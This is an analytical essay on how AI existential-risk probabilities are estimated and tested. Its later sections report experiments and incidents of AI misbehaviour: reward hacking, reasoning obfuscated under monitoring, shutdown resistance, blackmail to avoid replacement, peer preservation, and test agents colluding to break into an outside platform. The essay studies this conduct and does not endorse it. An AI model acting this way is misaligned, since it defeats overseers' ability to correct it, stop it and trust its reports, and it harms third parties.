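In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1 in 64. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking the correlation between stages. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the later ones should rise.

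Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the Multiple Stage Fallacy. Carlsmith sees two ways it could affect his own estimate. It is hard to imagine having really learned that the earlier premises are true, and people are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. That reluctance alone can greatly lower the final estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than 53% from a six-step argument, or more than 28% from the same argument split into twelve steps.

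As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he already knew his earlier answer and was used to thinking in terms of six premises. He gives a better defence in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he says that people may not notice how many things have to be true at once if nobody splits a claim into parts.

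*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different worry, about the choice of final outcome in the chain. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but the reviewer would rather ask what has to go right for the world to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If this takes six achievements, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance of reaching safety is only 26%. Reluctance to give high probabilities then makes safety look less likely, whereas in Carlsmith's framing it makes catastrophe look less likely.

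Splitting a claim into steps therefore doesn't always bias the estimate towards low risk. An author could build one chain of steps for catastrophe and another for avoiding it, then check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one chain contains a mistake, and comparing the two may show where it is.

### What an average hides

*Dissolving AI Risk* uses Carlsmith's structure to reach a "best estimate" of 1.6% for catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. It draws on a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. Ordinary ways of summarising their answers gave a risk between 10% and 50%. The 1.6% figure comes from treating each step as a range of possible values and looking at how the results spread out.

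As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that a catastrophe needs three steps, and that the real probability of each is either 10% or 90%. We have no idea which, and learning about one step wouldn't help us estimate the others.

| Steps with a real probability of 90% | Chance that this is our situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
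| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 10% in seven of the eight cases, because one step with a low probability is enough to keep it there. The ordinary average is 12.5%, but almost three quarters of that comes from the eighth case. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the eight values and taking the eighth root, is only 2.7%.

The essay is right that we can probably be in a low-risk world even when the average risk is high, but that doesn't make the lower number the probability of catastrophe. Someone who had to bet on the outcome in this example, or insure against it, should use 12.5%, because they can't rule out the high-risk case. That figure also assumes the three steps are independent. If they were all high or all low together, the average would rise to 36.5%.

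The essay is more useful as advice about research. In its example, finding out whether one step has a probability of 10% or 90% would be far more useful than refining the average. The essay suggests studying whether people could stop an AI that had already acquired substantial resources. Self-described experts differed most from the others on this question, putting the chance that people would fail at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. The essay does not treat 1.6% as negligible, and says that a risk of death that high would make anyone think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

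### The case against using these numbers in policy

Some policy proposals already rely on such figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, cites several estimates, which cover different outcomes under different conditions. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", the personal estimates of company leaders, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if people build AI that outperforms humans at every task.

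Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the whole practice of estimating the probability of catastrophe. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without seeing the evidence. They think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes those people an explanation of it, and that a forecaster could supply one in only three ways.

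One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is induction from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

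A probability can also be deduced from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together, these give a defensible probability for a disaster that no human has witnessed. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power an AGI would need. These estimates are based on guesses about the human brain and leave out loss of control.

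That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records can't show whom to trust here. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, it takes about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster will score higher under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

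Those figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. People could therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events. But a thousand settled questions about floods and elections would not show how well someone forecasts extinction by AI, so the objection about track records depends on the missing reference class.

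Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, which discourages very low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the numbers. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof in politics, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

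They accept forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined outcomes, such as test results or economic effects, and don't ask forecasters to stop. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it.

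### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words like "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Numbers at least let people see where they disagree.

In her example, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both then learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic raises their estimate to one in a thousand and the worried person only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%.

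The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe already give a probability of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had just said "very unlikely". It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because it shows how easily even someone who works on forecasting can make mistakes with tiny probabilities.

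Hickman's best evidence comes from forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did well on an unusual event without an obvious reference class, but they had daily news and an answer within weeks, and people forecasting extinction have neither.

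Narayanan and Kapoor object that a repeated survey might give different numbers. Hickman considers that a strength, because a forecast should change when the evidence does. This is right as long as new evidence causes the change, but we learn nothing about AI from a change caused by different wording or a different group of respondents.

### What surveys of experts measure

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It posted the report on the 2024 survey in September 2026, but researchers still use the 2023 survey for comparison. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The question did not specify a time frame.

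The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median describes a typical respondent, who was not very worried. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. It is the better figure for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. Since the mean is about three times the median, a campaigner and a sceptic can both quote the survey accurately while giving very different figures.

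Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did so. In a discussion of the survey, one critic argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened it. In the extreme case where everyone who did not reply would have answered 0%, the median would fall to zero and the mean to about 2.4%. Nonresponse could therefore make the headline figure much too high, but even the lower mean would be a reason for concern.

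A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event, surveyed before it started. Their question was adapted from the AI Impacts one, but it included the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. We can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

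In a more demanding exercise in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute paid them for persuading one another over several months.

| Group | Lower quarter of answers ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
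|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, and a follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from broader differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in other fields. But the superforecasters built their records mostly by forecasting events a few months or years ahead, and it is not clear that the skill carries over to forecasts about a new technology that extend to 2100.

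These figures are also not directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, whose question included permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. An expert who expected AI to take over but keep humans alive would give a high answer to AI Impacts and a low one to the Institute.

### How wording changes the answer

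The Institute also asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. People rarely write percentages below 1%, while "1 in X" makes them think of lotteries. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Either way, most of the graduates can't have had a stable probability in mind. The experiment doesn't show that experts would be as easy to move, but nobody should assume that they are immune.

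titotal expects estimates of the probability of catastrophe to range widely. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but nothing similar limits how small a probability can be. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might think it modest to give Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. This kind of modesty always raises estimates of the probability of rare events.

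More data would not necessarily help. titotal describes a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the data span a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extrapolation extends ten-millionfold beyond it, so a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

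Groupthink can hide this uncertainty. If a well-known person says 5%, others may adjust their answers towards it, and the agreement then looks like independent confirmation. Language models may be an extreme example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question word for word, five times at each reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

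The models' agreement is poor evidence about the risk because the models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. More expensive models also gave higher answers, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. More capable models might contain more information about what AI can do, or they might just repeat a different part of what people have written. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the answers persist.

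The threshold for a catastrophe matters as much as the wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost by Carlsmith's figures. This low threshold makes the result less alarming than it sounds beside an estimate of 5% with no deadline.

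Some forecasters have turned to narrower questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated losses from cybercrime, the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model, and the chance of a smaller disaster caused by AI. For many questions, the panel gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress, which partly isolates the risk from rapid progress. Unlike a P(doom), these forecasts can be scored even if the events happen, because the events would leave survivors.

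## Whether the claims can be tested, and what tests have found

Nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction if it came true. Critics use this as an objection to the whole case for existential risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. He complained that these questions mostly went unanswered, apart from the reply that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

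AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes Andreessen calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being with billions of years of evolution behind it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines have a survival instinct, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need one, since it keeps itself running only in order to play chess. Experimenters can test whether real systems behave like that, so Andreessen's claim is partly testable too.

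### Mechanize's case, premise by premise

The most detailed version of the charge comes from the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The three have a stake in the dispute, since their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They think a theory of how AI training works should also predict something about today's systems, and that otherwise it is unfalsifiable in practice. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

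Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems motives that nobody intended. They compare it to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. The difference from evolution is real, but adjusting the connections directly doesn't guarantee the intended result, as the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests was trained this way.

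As evidence of "alien drives", the book's online appendix lists cases such as blackmail in an experiment, cheating on programming tasks, extreme flattery, and an antisemitic outburst by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. But that theory is also hard to refute, because people have done almost everything at some time. A test that separates the two theories would need to name in advance a behaviour that one of them rules out.

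The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which they consider possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison relies on long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has such experience with AI systems more capable than people, so the two sides still disagree about how likely harmful motives are before considering a system's behaviour.

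Barnett and colleagues think the hardest claim to test is that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason for a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see and correct problems. They say such correction has already worked, since language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

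Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the sharp line unexplained, and adds that a misaligned superintelligence might lose. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would hinder it, as would other AI systems that monitored it. However, Barnett and colleagues' alternative, repeated testing, works only as long as failures stay visible and small, because people can correct only the problems they notice.

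### What a test short of catastrophe can settle

The usual reply to the charge is that researchers can test the steps leading to a catastrophe, even though they can't use a catastrophe as the test. This is correct but incomplete. Each premise in the book's argument would look weaker after certain results, none of which requires a disaster.

| Premise | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
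| Training produces motives that nobody intended | Systems keep to the intended goal when conditions change, and researchers who examine their networks find no other |
| Good behaviour is weak evidence of good motives | Systems behave the same whether or not they have reason to think that someone is watching |
| Safety methods will fail on the first system strong enough to win | Methods developed on weaker models keep working on every stronger generation |
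| A misaligned system would win | In realistic exercises, strong systems lose to defenders who have slightly weaker AI |

Such results would also change the final estimate. If experiments persuaded Carlsmith to lower the probability of his alignment premise from 40% to 10%, his original estimate of 5% would fall to 1.3%.

A harder problem is that rival theories can predict the same things for years. In July 2025, several of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did, attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future. They found none, according to their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed, for example, that nobody had solved alignment and that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests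 miss. Evidence of misalignment in today's systems therefore can't show which camp is right. They call for measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

This weakens the accusation against Yudkowsky, because an optimist whose predictions match his for the next few years is equally hard to refute. It doesn't answer another complaint by Barnett and colleagues, that MIRI's thinkers did not foresee today's language models and then said each surprise had been compatible with their theories all along. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt and Amodei in 2013 that 10,000 good results would not have shown the programmers what their system was pursuing, so he didn't invent that defence after chatbots turned out friendly. But Barnett and colleagues object precisely to beliefs that survive 10,000 results that seem to contradict them.

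A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty is a reason not to be very sure of it. Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, and says the same of sceptics who declare victory.

*Why They Disagree* offers some evidence about which tests could change minds. It used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk stated by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describe current technology similarly, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, but if this pattern is general,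 another list of today's models' failures will change few minds. A study of how failures change as models improve would have a better chance.

### Whether "speculative risk" is a usable category

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines a risk as speculative if we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10% risk of nuclear war is different because the uncertainty is mostly about events that haven't happened yet, so more observation won't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

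Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the machine in the famous thought experiment would never get the chance to turn the world into paperclips. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave a similar system control of anything important. Systems might learn to pass early tests by deception, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem. They say defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect whatever the system might attack.

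In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues that the distinction between speculative risks and other risks is incoherent, because forecasters have no objective probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and someone who knew the whole future would give either 0% or 100% for each of war and AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project also argues that neglecting speculative risks would be dangerous even if the category were coherent. Its example is early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the growth in COVID-19 cases, while others thought a global disaster required too many unproven assumptions. It admits that it could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

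The category seems usable to me only for a narrower purpose than setting priorities, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a disaster would cost 100, has a 2% probability, and can be prevented by a shield that costs 1. The expected loss is 2, so the shield is worth buying. If a telescope that costs 0.1 could show in time whether the disaster is coming, buying the telescope first would lower the average cost to 0.12, because we would need the shield only 2% of the time. Without a telescope that works in time, we should buy the shield even if the risk is speculative. We should therefore respond to a speculative risk by funding research quickly rather than ignoring it.

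Narayanan and Kapoor's later position is compatible with this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that governments may sometimes act on undemonstrated harms, but want a stronger justification for doing so. They prefer measures that help wherever an attack comes from, such as finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids. The AI Futures Project agrees that such defences are valuable while AI is near human level. It doubts they would hold against a superintelligence, much as a good password stops an ordinary criminal but not a national intelligence service.

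### How some earlier predictions have fared

In the joint essay in Asterisk, both camps agreed on some predictions. They expected AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, which is largely happening. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. An independent discovery by an AI before then would refute this prediction, but they didn't specify how much human guidance a discovery could involve and still count as independent.

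The book by Yudkowsky and Soares is harder to test. In its long fictional example, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, by the end of its training. It then escapes, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus thought it implausible that a company would do no real safety testing on such a system and that nobody would suspect an AI of the attacks. But the book presents Sable as one possible story, so if events went differently, that would count only against reading the story as a forecast of specific events.

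*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives dates and quantities, though the result depends on which quantity one picks. Its authors gave an overall figure of 65%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, which the authors themselves estimated at only 17% of what they had predicted. METR's later estimate for Anthropic has made that part of the forecast look more accurate.

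In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in any AI system, but her examples of reward hacking included some from outside the laboratory. In one of them, an American healthcare system used an algorithm that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients.

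### From a warning to a measured curve

The healthcare algorithm illustrates Goodhart's law, an old idea in economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. AI risk theorists go further and predict that optimizing an imperfect measure enough will make the real result worse. Leo Gao and colleagues tested that prediction and plotted the result as a curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

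Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements and then scores new answers. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao's team let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, trained chatbots to score well on the imitations, and watched what happened to the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

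R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

- R is the gold score, which starts at 0.
- d is the distance that training has moved the chatbot from its original version. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
- α and β are constants that depend on the size of the smaller reward model and the amount of data it learned from.

The table shows the curve for invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

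| Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The chatbot improves at first because the imitation is partly right. After the peak, its score from the imitation keeps rising while its gold-standard score falls. The formula also implies that the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which the gold-standard score peaks, whatever its constants.

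Larger chatbots gained less from the training but did not exploit the imitation noticeably more than smaller ones, which is less alarming than the theory might suggest. Hadshar cites a different study in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong, sometimes suddenly. The effect of capability therefore seems to depend on the task. In the chatbot experiments, the common precaution of penalizing a chatbot for moving away from its original version did not improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance from that version.

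*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simpler curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

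This work supports the claim that reward hacking is a general result of optimizing an imperfect measure. Engineers can also use the finding directly, by stopping training near the peak. The harm in these experiments was a worse chatbot. For a catastrophe, the decline would have to affect something far more important and go unnoticed until it was too late. The second condition is easier to meet than the first, because there is no gold score to watch outside an experiment.

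Training can also make a problem harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning often no longer revealed the intention. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated its success.

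This supports the prediction that penalising the signs of bad behaviour can teach a system to stop showing them. It also weakens the case for relying on Barnett and colleagues' method of noticing problems and patching them, since this kind of patch leaves fewer signs to notice. But it doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because training can remove a sentence from a model's reasoning without giving the model a plan to hide something. The researchers did notice the change, and they advise developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to models' written reasoning.

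### The shutdown experiments

The theorems about shutdown derive an agent's behaviour from certain assumed preferences. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested how language models behave, in an experiment Thorstad describes. Thirteen leading models worked on a list of maths problems, and partway through they were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

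Instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind then investigated why the models resisted shutdown. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that it often suspected the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. They compare it to an escape-room player who hears that taking the key will end the game and assumes that the real challenge is to get the key anyway. When they made clear that shutdown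 came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini. It also disappeared when they asked the models to shut down after finishing the task, which removed the conflict.

Some readers did not accept "ambiguity" as the explanation. One pointed out that people who are told to take a maths quiz and to let go of their pen when asked don't normally hide the pen. Another argued that instrumental convergence predicts this result. In this reader's view, the model works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and clearer instructions outweigh that reasoning but don't remove it. The researchers replied that a goal someone gives a model for one task is much less worrying than a goal it carries from task to task, because the person can add a constraint that always comes first. The second reader answered that this would not help much, since nearly every task would give the model the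 same reason to stay on.

The two teams disagree less than it may appear. One of the original experimenters has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task rather than a general wish to survive, which is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system will sometimes protect its own operation as a means to an end. It also counts against the view that today's models strongly value survival for its own sake, because one clear sentence usually stopped the resistance.

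Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophe. The models were doing maths problems, so their resistance hurt nobody. The test covered only one task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the persistent resistance. A more informative test would use a goal that came from training rather than from an instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda expected resistance to be stronger in that case, which matters most to the argument because nobody could remove the goal by rewriting an instruction.

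### Blackmail, and how to describe it

In Anthropic's best-known experiment, from 2025, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested other models and removed the conflict between the system's goals and the company's. Most models still resorted to blackmail, even in a version where, according to the emails, the replacement would have exactly the same priorities.

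This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. A reader replying to Rajamanoharan and Nanda quoted a passage from Anthropic's report in which some models reasoned that, because they had served the company well, replacing them must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claim about the replacement, or invented a rule that allowed them to preserve themselves. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

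The result supports the claim that some systems will harm a person to avoid replacement, even if nobody has given them a goal that requires it. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the experimenters wrote a scenario with a threat, a secret and very few other ways out. Avoiding replacement is also a much narrower goal than controlling the future.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises how researchers interpret such results, comparing research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language, until his trainers studied video recordings and concluded that he was mostly copying their signs. The paper argues that research on scheming has similar weaknesses: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories, and words that attribute human thoughts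 to a system without good reason. It does not dismiss the possibility that AI systems scheme or pose an existential risk.

The criticism applies more to some studies than to others. Schlatter's team varied the instructions systematically, and DeepMind's follow-up was the kind of control the paper recommends. Anthropic also ran a control, a version without a conflict of goals, which ruled out one of the simpler explanations. The criticism applies more to a single memorable transcript of a model threatening an executive, which is closer to the videos of Nim.

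The wording is still a problem in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers called this "peer preservation" and suggested it might be "something resembling AI solidarity". They also offered a simpler explanation, that the models were following patterns in human writing, where people often protect one another. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by replacing the other model with a useful database. If the models protected the database just as often, "solidarity" would be the wrong word. The danger might be the same either way, but the remedy would probably differ.

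### When agents act together

Some evidence now comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

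Three years earlier, Hadshar had found no public case of misaligned power-seeking, and this incident comes close to one. The agents gained access and information they were not supposed to have, apparently because it would help them do well on the test, as instrumental convergence predicts. They also harmed an outside company while they were still being tested. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the paperclip robot, in which they expect systems to fail in harmless settings before anyone trusts them with important ones.

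This is several steps short of a catastrophe. The test was about hacking, so the agents used skills their task called for, though against a target no one had given them. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to get a better score, and nothing in its findings suggests they sought lasting control over anything. They also left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what had happened.

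It is hard to say how common such incidents are. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European law may leave similar cases unreported. It also mentions two others that came to light later, one involving the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and one involving an Australian government health portal in June. Without reliable reporting, researchers can't tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent or just more visible.

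## How the models compare with safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power build their risk models on incident records, which AI lacks. A risk model for a nuclear power station covers one plant with known parts and a single purpose, generating electricity. Engineers name the hazards, such as a broken coolant pipe, and look up how often pumps and valves have failed in service or in tests. From this they estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core, how often radioactive material would then escape, and how much harm it would do outside the plant. The regulator can then make a decision by comparing these estimates with the level of risk it tolerates.

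*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a boat only on evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and tests. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. It would reject Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, but it would also reject a nuclear engineer's. A safety argument without a probability can therefore be good engineering, as long as other people can check it.

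Experience led the nuclear industry to accept probabilistic methods. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply them to a whole plant on a large scale. Four years later, equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. The older analysis, which used a fixed list of accidents, was poorly suited to predicting such combinations, but the new methods could model them.

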